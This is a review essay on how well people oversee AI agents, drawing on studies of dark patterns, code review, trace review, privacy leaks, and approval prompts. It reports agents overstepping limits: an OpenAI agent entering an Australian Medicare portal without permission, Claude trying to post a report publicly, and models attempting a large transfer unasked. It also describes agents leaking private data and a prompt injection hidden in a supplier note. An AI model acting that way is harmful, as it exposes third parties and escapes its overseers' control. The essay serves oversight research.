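A dark pattern is a design that steers people into a choice they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box for sharing personal data that is already ticked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks on these sites themselves and oversaw Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

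Tang and colleagues report that people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for the dark pattern than people working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks. In their published rates, however, supervisors did better in only ten tasks and worse in two, and everyone in both groups avoided the dark pattern in the other four. Averaged over the 16 tasks, the avoidance rate was 85% for supervisors and 72% for people working alone. Each task's rate comes from only about 11 people per group.

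This comparison doesn't show how much the supervisor added to the agent, because the alternative was a person doing the task without an agent. An earlier phase of the study fills part of the gap. When Operator worked without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Splitting the tasks accordingly gives these average avoidance rates:

| Dark patterns | People working alone | People supervising |
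| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 11 that the agent avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 where the agent stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a supervisor who approved everything would have scored 100% on the first 11. The supervisors' own judgement mattered in the other five, where they avoided the manipulation only slightly more than half the time. That was better than people managed alone, perhaps because the agent's pause drew attention to the decision. But when a site wrongly implied that visitors had to create an account, only 25% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 40% of people working alone. Participants often regarded compulsory registration as normal.

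Supervisors could also avoid a dark pattern without noticing it, because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that supervising improved detection. Every task contained a dark pattern, so the study doesn't show how often these supervisors would have stopped harmless work.

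The interviews suggest why supervisors noticed so little. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulative claims attached to the others. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one of them said. Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the site later and thought they might be too small. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which attention narrows to the path the agent has taken.

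People also had to divide their attention between two panels, one showing the agent's plan as text and the other showing its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as the page changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. In aviation experiments, people monitored automation well when it was their only task but badly when they had other work. Supervising an agent seems to create a second task, because people have to work out what the agent is doing before they can judge whether it should be doing it.

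Watching a real agent could be harder than watching the recordings, because participants didn't have to sit through the long waits between actions, when a user at work would probably turn to something else. But people have more reason to pay attention when an agent is spending their own money than when they are watching a recording with fictional personal details.

### Reviewing code that passes its tests

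People who review an agent's work after it finishes can see all of it and usually have more time. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find silent defects this way. Thirty-six programmers, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent that edited their file directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

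One task was to add up a club member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Neither the example in the instructions nor a test with a cancelled charge revealed this. A participant could have found the error by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They noticed a few more than that. The researchers reconstructed what happened in each case from messages, test runs and edits:

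| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
| :-- | :-- |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People who hadn't checked for a specific risk fixed two more defects, bringing the total to 28. If those two count as noticed, the detection rate was 32 out of 71, or 45%.

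Almost all the programmers checked something. They missed defects mostly because their checks weren't aimed at a particular fault, such as when they reran the example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. If every programmer had checked a risk specific to the task and been as successful as those who did, they would have fixed about 46 defects instead of 28. That estimate is optimistic, because programmers who didn't think of a useful test may also have been worse at interpreting its results. In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Pilots and medical students have made the same kind of error with the right information in front of them.

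The programmers' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for fixed defects and 3.5 for missed ones. Time spent was a better indicator than either rating. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect.

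Skill in Python mattered more than practice with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. This is another reason not to treat the habits of Anthropic's experienced users as evidence of skill at finding errors.

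People in the experiment resolved 39% of the silent defects, but nobody approved the agent's edits one at a time, so the experiment can't show how removing confirmation affects detection. Prompts might have made some people read code that they otherwise skipped. But a prompt would have presented the same faulty refund code, and somebody who couldn't think of the right test afterwards might not have thought of it at the prompt either. An experiment that gave prompts to half of the programmers could settle this.

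The figure also depends on which defects were chosen. Programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in the hardest task. The experimental setting could also have raised or lowered the rate. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. But the tasks were exercises, and one participant admitted making less effort because the work felt unimportant.

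### What a visible failure does to attention

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. They then learned how their solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the second half. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose more relevant ones and understood the results better. One participant, surprised by a failure, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. The improvement may also have come from practice. Developers seldom get a report of the defects they have just missed, so the 28% figure may be closer to what happens at work.

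Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often people fixed a silent defect after the agent's code had visibly failed its tests. People fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success may undo the effect.

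That explanation fits the 50% better than the 9%. If a visible failure raised attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, the rate among people in that half of the experiment who hadn't yet seen one. Chance is the most likely reason it fell further, because the 11 cases came from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. With both groups combined, people who had seen a visible failure caught about as many silent defects as people who hadn't.

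It is still plausible that users who see an agent fail would check its work carefully for only a task or two and then relax again. This would matter for agents that usually succeed, because the next silent defect might be weeks away.

### Reading the record of what an agent did

When an agent does work such as comparing prices on websites, there is no code to test, so the reviewer has to rely on the answer and the trace, a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, conducted at Microsoft Research, of how people use traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and records its actions as text and screenshots.

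In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a pizza order when the browser showed two, and the participant read the log and believed it. A reviewer who has only the agent's own account can't catch that kind of error.

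The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A text summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, for instance that the family didn't live in the state and so didn't qualify for residents' prices. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. The tasks also differed between the three designs, which may explain part of the gap.

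People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. But an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution. The developers who assumed that an agent's plan accurately described its work could have missed errors for the same reason.

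For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and compared it with the ordinary one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of them wrong, in roughly five minutes apiece. These are the main results:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
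| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the published figures, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, a detection rate of 54%. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer, whereas two people using the ordinary display did. The time saved could also be due to chance, since there were so few participants.

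The rise in confidence is more worrying, although its size is uncertain too. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. A person who sees a column of ticks and a plausible process may feel that someone has already checked the work. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere.

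Even a perfect trace of the agent's actions doesn't list what the agent failed to do. When the agent collected recipes, it often missed some because it hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible. One participant in the last study said they were trusting the agent to search completely and could only check individual facts. To find a missing recipe, the user has to search the site again, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

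### Whether review can replace a prompt

In the invented example of 1,000 actions, later review caught 30% of errors. It would have to catch 41% to make up for losing a habitual approver, and 78% to make up for losing a careful one. The programmers noticed 45% of silent defects, and participants in the last trace study caught 54% of wrong answers. Review at those rates could make up for losing the habitual approver but would fall well short of replacing the careful one.

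These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers find errors in practice, because half of the answers in the last trace study were wrong and the participants' only job was to judge them. Someone reviewing an agent that is right 19 times out of 20 has less reason to spend four minutes on each answer. Review also comes too late to prevent irreversible errors.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. Most of those would be harmless, since emails to customers are usually meant to be sent. But when one is a mistake, a person watching has to notice it before the agent acts.

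Watching and reviewing can also catch different errors in the same task. In the aquarium task, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Anthropic reports that on the most complex work, Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often as users interrupt it. Such questions can reach a user who has stopped watching, but the agent won't ask about a wrong assumption unless it recognises that it is unsure.

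An error that nobody notices during the run can take more work to fix later, because the agent keeps building on it. If the agent misreads a requirement two minutes into a 45-minute turn, the reviewer may have to discard most of the work even though every file is recoverable. Several participants in the first trace study wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

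## Do people notice when an agent discloses private information?

Many people don't notice when an agent's message discloses private information, even if they read it before the agent sends it. In a 300-person experiment, only 28.3% rejected an agent's indiscreet message and gave privacy as a reason. Such disclosures are hard to notice partly because a fact that is harmless in one message can be damaging in another.

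### When sharing information is an error

Under contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which it happens. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and the terms on which somebody originally shared it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. A filter that searched for addresses would flag both the form and the email, although only the email is a mistake.

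Disclosing information can be an error even when the information isn't secret. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who keep AI companions, describes an owner who rarely interfered with what her agent wrote in its diaries but stepped in as soon as it mentioned her occupation in a public forum. She hadn't chosen to share her occupation there, although her colleagues obviously knew it.

### What an approver can see

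Suppose that an online shop's checkout keeps crashing because of a fault in a free software library. A developer asks a coding agent to report the fault to the people who maintain the library. The agent saves part of the shop's server log in a file and asks to run this command:

`gh issue create --repo paylib/paylib --title "Crash at checkout" --body-file crash.log`

The command posts the file as an issue, an entry in the library's public bug tracker. The log contains the names and home addresses of 40 customers.

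| | What the command shows | What the approver needs to know |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Sender | nothing | the post will come from the shop's developer |
| Recipient | the name of a repository | anybody can read its issues |
| Subject | nothing | the log is about 40 customers |
| Type of information | the name of a log file | it includes names and home addresses |
| Terms | nothing | customers gave their addresses for delivery |

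The developer would have to open the file and check who can read the tracker. The action might be acceptable if the log left out the addresses, which the maintainers probably don't need to fix the fault, or if the full log went to the shop's own private tracker. If the agent pasted the log straight into the command, the addresses would be visible in the prompt, but perhaps among hundreds of lines of error messages.

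An automated check can lack the same facts. Claude Code's classifier isn't given the contents of files, so it would have to guess what `crash.log` contains. Anthropic has added a step that determines whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted place, but the classifier still has to infer what the agent is sending.

### Choosing between two messages

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested how well people review a message that an agent has written for them. They recruited 300 adults in the United States and gave each one of six fictional tasks, with 50 people per task. In every task, the agent's message disclosed something private:

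| Task | What the agent's message disclosed |
| :-- | :-- |
| Update colleagues on Slack | the user's financial hardship |
| Post about a coming trip on Facebook | detailed travel plans |
| Help a friend with a job opportunity | another candidate's traumatic experience |
| Post on Facebook as a therapist | details of a patient's recovery |
| Tell one's mother about work | confidential company information |
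| Post literary news as a book editor | inside information about a coming book |

Participants wrote their own message from the same fictional notes and calendar entries that the agent had used. They then read the agent's message and said whether they preferred theirs, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good. The researchers didn't mention privacy until after this choice.

Next, participants saw each private item listed separately, with a note on who would receive it and whose privacy was at stake. They rated on a seven-point scale how harmful it would be to disclose it. An item counted as harmful if that participant rated it at least "somewhat harmful". The researchers calculated what share of these harmful items a message contained. If a participant rated nothing as harmful, they counted the share as zero.

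On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of what they considered harmful to disclose. For the messages they chose, the figure was 38.4% if the people who said both messages looked good would have sent their own, and 55.0% if they would have let the agent's message go out. The second assumption fits an approval prompt better, because a person with no objection would normally approve. Altogether, 48.0% of people either preferred the agent's message or thought both were good.

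Both figures seem too high by the study's own definitions. Zhang and colleagues sorted participants into six groups by behaviour, and the choice of message could increase harmful disclosure in only one of them, the 64 people who favoured the agent's message and recognised the harm afterwards. Members of the other groups kept their own drafts, saw no harm in any of the items, or had disclosed just as much themselves. Among these 64 people, the rate rose from 9.6% to between 70.6% and 100%. Averaged over all 300 participants, this adds 13 to 19 percentage points, which gives an overall rate of about 29% to 35%. Four people didn't fit any group, but they could barely change this range. The published range may include people who chose the agent's message and rated nothing in it as harmful. Even at 29%, harmful disclosure would have nearly doubled.

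### Who noticed the disclosure

The 28.3% who noticed were the 85 people who kept their own draft and mentioned privacy when explaining why. One said the agent's version "seems to have grabbed info that seems a little confidential".

Another 38 people kept their own draft and later recognised the harm, but privacy wasn't their reason for keeping it. Many wanted a message that sounded like them. They prevented the disclosure by accident, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that such people would switch to the agent's version if the agent wrote better.

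The 28.3% somewhat understates the detection rate, because 80 participants saw no harm in any of the items, even after the researchers pointed them out, and so had no error to detect by their own standard. Of the other 220, about 39% rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. A few more may have noticed the disclosure without mentioning it.

The user's own standard may not be the right one when the information is about someone else. Participants tended to rate other people's information as less harmful to disclose than their own. In the book-editor task, their drafts contained only 2% of what they considered harmful, but 23% of what the researchers had labelled as private. One participant playing the therapist wrote a Facebook post that included the patient's name. If patients and employers did the rating, the number of errors would probably be higher and the detection rate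 lower.

### What the experiment leaves open

Everyone in the experiment reviewed the message before it was sent, so the study can't show how much harm a confirmation step prevents. If the agent's messages had all been sent automatically, they would have disclosed everything that the 220 people considered harmful, an average of about 73% across the sample. Compared with the recalculated 29% to 35%, this roughly suggests that review prevented at least half of the harmful disclosure, although some of that was accidental.

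An ordinary approver may do worse than the participants, who had just written a message of their own. Writing it gave them time to think about what to include, and it gave them an alternative to send. A person who clicks "approve" on an email usually has neither. But a real user could often delete the offending sentence, which participants couldn't do.

The messages came from older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70B. Zhang and colleagues also picked tasks in which the agent's message disclosed every item on their list, so the results don't show how often agents make this mistake.

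### Noticing with and without approval

A follow-up experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, did compare agents with and without user approval. In it, 450 people used an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

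Some participants had to approve or edit each message. Others could only watch while the agent sent everything. For a third group, the agent sent most messages by itself but asked for approval when software detected something sensitive. Afterwards, participants said whether the agent had disclosed sensitive information. Among those whose agent had access to all their information, these shares recognised that it had:

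| Arrangement | Recognised the disclosure |
| :-- | :-- |
| Approval for every message | 62% |
| No approval | 58% |
| Approval only when software detected a risk | 68% |

Each percentage seems to come from 50 people, so the difference between always asking and never asking is two people. The true effect of approval on noticing could be zero or 20 percentage points. The higher rate with selective approval could also be due to chance. The software used the same reminders in all three arrangements, so the 58% may be higher than for people who watch an agent without help. The software missed about 16% of the sensitive messages.

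Approval would affect what people could prevent even if it did not affect what they noticed. Unlike the people who only watched, those who had to approve each message could prevent the disclosure by removing the private detail.

### When the prompt names the disclosure

People did much better when the prompt stated what the agent would reveal or read. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, three of the seven unauthorised actions involved private information. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 let the assistant read private messages, 12 let it read recent bank transactions, and 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Overall, they refused 70% of these requests.

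In the message experiment, by contrast, participants had to pick out the private detail themselves from an otherwise useful text. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about similar cases.

Reading private messages or bank transactions doesn't disclose them to another person, but harm may come several steps later, when the agent uses what it has read. Many of the failures in *PrivacyFlow* (2026) arose when the agent picked up something sensitive in one setting and used it in another. An approver could reasonably allow an agent to read some emails and, an hour later, to send a project update, without connecting the two. A prompt that showed the accumulated consequences of the agent's actions might help.

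People who worry about privacy don't necessarily check for leaks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned that agents would leak personal data. More concerned developers were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent a task, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did. If an agent sends personal data to the wrong place, the finished code may contain no trace of it, so developers without a log might never find out.

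### How current agents leak information

Newer agents still disclose too much in tests designed to provoke it. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents that operate email, calendars and other personal applications. Twelve leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Sometimes an agent copied private details that were on the screen next to what it needed. In other scenarios, it answered a vague request with far too much information or sent information to someone who shouldn't have it.

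*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected credentials and explicit identifiers far better than information about a person's circumstances and behaviour. People probably also find disclosures of the second kind harder to notice. A password is often easy to recognise, but nobody can tell from the words "he's back at work after treatment" whether the recipient is supposed to know. The results don't show how common leaks are in daily use, because *AgentCIScope* kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something.

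*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that 34.6% of the agents it studied had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners in posts on a public platform, including health and financial problems. The owners hadn't put this information in the agents' public settings. Some of the disclosures may not have been errors, because the language model used to identify them couldn't detect whether an owner had privately agreed to one.

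An agent can also reveal information without writing it down. In one test from *AgentTell* (2026), Claude noted that it wouldn't share which subscription its user had, then opened the help page for the "Plus" plan on another company's site. Anyone monitoring that site's traffic could infer the subscription, but a person approving each action would have seen only a request to open a help page. Agents gave information away in 57% of the 1,383 sessions in which they had recorded an intention to keep it private. *SPILLage* (2026) defines oversharing by web agents to include any action that an outsider can observe, such as a click.

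### Why disclosure is harder to catch than broken code

An agent that leaks information has often done what the user asked, as in 67 of the 87 privacy violations in *PrivacyFlow*. If the maintainers receive the shop's crash log and fix the library, the developer has good reason to be satisfied, even though the log contains addresses. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers overlooked faulty code that passed its tests, but the right input would have exposed the fault. No such test would reveal the leak, because the addresses don't make anything malfunction. A company can scan outgoing text for personal data, but to tell whether sending it is a violation, the company also needs to know who will receive the text and on what terms it holds the data.

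Private details can make an agent's work look better. Among the 64 participants who overlooked harm in the agent's message, 56% praised the message for being more detailed. A reviewer checking whether a bug report is clear and complete might likewise prefer the one with the full log.

People who use broken code often complain, but people harmed by a disclosure may not know that it happened. *GapLeak* (2026), which studies agents that browse the web while logged in to a user's accounts, found that the exposed data routinely included details about family members, travelling companions and other contacts, who weren't there to object. In the crash-log example, the developer approves a post that reveals 40 customers' addresses, not the developer's own, and the customers have no part in the conversation with the agent.

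Finding a disclosure afterwards also helps less than finding a bug afterwards. The developer can ask the library's maintainers to delete the issue, but GitHub may already have emailed it to people who follow the project. Later review can limit the damage and let the shop warn its customers, but it can't make the addresses private again. So if a company removes the approval prompt for actions that send information outside, preventing disclosures depends almost entirely on a check that runs before the action.

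### A report bound for a public website

In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The agent tried to upload the same report for the same purpose both times, but to a different recipient on the second attempt. A user answering prompts would have seen two requests to upload the same file, the second after a technical failure, when people are keen to finish the job. Noticing the new destination would have depended largely on recognising the site's name.

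This case shows that an automated check can catch this kind of error, but not how reliably. Anthropic chose it as one of three successes to illustrate the benefits of auto mode. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. We also don't know whether a person would have refused the upload, since nobody had to decide whether to allow it.

### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

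In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and no check stopped it. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then got the server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to carry out its instructions. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

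OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. The agent still took non-public data from a system it had no permission to enter, so its access was an error whatever the files contained.

The dates show how slowly people can discover such an error when nobody approves the actions:

| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
| :-- | :-- |
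| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the vulnerability. |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June. Time zones probably explain the difference in dates, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

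OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People couldn't have approved every action at that scale. An approver who didn't understand web security might not have helped much, because a request to a government statistics site looks like a normal part of research on medical spending. The portal's owners didn't notice the intrusion at the time either. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

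Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the government, a delay unrelated to detection. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email. If the files had contained patients' records, those patients would have gone nearly three months without a warning.

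## Can people be asked less often without losing detection?

Software can ask for approval less often without losing detection if it picks out harmful actions well enough, or if people judge the remaining prompts better. If it refers a share *q* of harmful actions to a person, who stops a share *h* of those, the person stops *q* × *h* of all harmful actions. In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 13.6% overall. If fewer prompts kept the refusal rate at 17%, the software could fail to refer up to a fifth of harmful actions before detection fell below 13.6%.

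Researchers have tested several designs that might raise *q* or *h*. Some results are encouraging, but most come from recorded runs with no human approver, or from short sessions in which errors were common.

### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes how the browser agent of that name decides when to ask for approval. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. For actions labeled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

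Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a finer scale:

- **No effect**, such as reading a file.
- **Restorable**: the agent can put back the previous state, and no outsider has seen the change.
- **Compensable**: a further step gets close enough to the previous state at a known cost.
- **Hard to recover**: repair needs another person or open-ended effort. Changes to access rights belong here.
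- **Irreversible**, such as disclosing information or destroying the only copy of something.

By default, their software asks about the last three classes. Once the agent has read data in a session, it also treats any later action in that session that could send data out as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination.

To test these rules, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and counted the prompts each rule would have produced. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action.

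| Rule for asking | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions that trigger a prompt (of 29) |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Only high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes plus the session rule | 1,904 | 29 |

Asking only about severe actions cut prompts by 43% compared with asking about every change, but also halved the number of attack actions that would have reached a person. To stop as many attack actions, people would have to refuse twice as large a share of the ones they saw. The reversibility rules didn't reduce the number of prompts. They covered 11 more attack actions, but only because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

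Nobody answered these prompts, so the replay can't show what a person would have stopped. If people refused the same share of prompts as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped about four of the 29.

### How the ranking can fail

People can disagree about how reversible an action is. Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions and matched the project's own draft classes for only 75 of them. Most of the other ratings were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change or who could reverse it.

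A model that ranks actions can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *WebGuard* (2025), a model that rates clicks on websites overstated the risk of ticking the box that acknowledges the privacy terms in a US passport application. Its instructions were to judge each click in isolation, ignoring how it might contribute to later steps. That should prevent some false alarms, but it also hides harm that builds up over several steps.

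Agents do not reliably judge when to ask for confirmation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which three models tried to transfer $5 million without asking. The transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33.

Reversibility is also a poor measure of harm. An agent can restart a server that it shut down by mistake, but customers can't use the service in the meantime. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) seemed to want confirmation more for actions that were irreversible or visible to others than for the task with the highest stakes, although the tasks differed in several ways. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and many such changes are reversible.

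Even a good ranking helps only if people read the prompts that remain. Prescribers accepted more drug alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, which is a hopeful sign. But in Yan's experiment, people were no better at refusing overreach when software cut the number of prompts. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. These developers may be more trusting, but they would also choose to receive the fewest prompts.

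### Approving a plan

Plan approval replaces many prompts with one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight. The assistant began with a sound plan for three of the tasks and a flawed one for the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, do both, or do neither.

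Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The published averages imply that, among the 127 who couldn't edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the sound ones, so their trust gave no indication of which plans were flawed.

Some of that trust was reasonable, because the assistant completed one of the flawed plans correctly about three times in four. Another flawed plan combined two currency trades in a single step, and the assistant never carried it out correctly unless someone had edited the plan. Only about 16% of the people who couldn't edit that plan distrusted it. The study measured trust, not refusals, so it doesn't show how many people would have rejected the plan if asked to approve it.

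Editing the plans helped little. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made plans that were already sound slightly worse on average.

Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. In about 115 of these, the assistant chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In almost as many, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

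The assistant chose those details after the user had seen the plan, so no one could have caught the mistakes by reading it. When the task was to plan a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of people who couldn't check individual actions got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could.

Per-action checks therefore caught some errors that plan approval couldn't, but missed most such errors. Across all six tasks, the checks made no consistent difference. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the assistant completed 54% of tasks correctly without the checks and 53% with them. Newer agents probably get fewer details wrong.

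Plan approval can still catch a misunderstood request or a clumsy approach. A prompt when the agent departs from its plan could catch some later errors. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted such a prompt, compared with 34% of the others. But the prompt would appear only if the software recognised the departure.

### Showing what several actions add up to

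A harmful action can look harmless in a confirmation prompt when the harm depends on earlier steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. When the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, the recipient and file name both look fine, but sending it would break the user's instruction.

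Their interface quotes the user's original instruction beside the pending action. A short statement then connects the earlier steps to that action: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor. The user still has to judge whether this is allowed.

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

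| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

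Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, and it is uncertain whether showing the consequence helped further. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of showing it, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points in favour to 3.8 against. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. A single statement may be too short to explain that connection.

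People also became more willing to refuse requests. When the consequence statement replaced the short description, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and their criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. They were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but part of the gain in detection came from refusing more requests of both kinds. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had much more reason to be suspicious than a developer at work.

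The automated monitor that would supply these statements was tested separately, without human approvers. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions, missed 7, and returned "unknown" for the other 6. It wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could block actions, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52. The same agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

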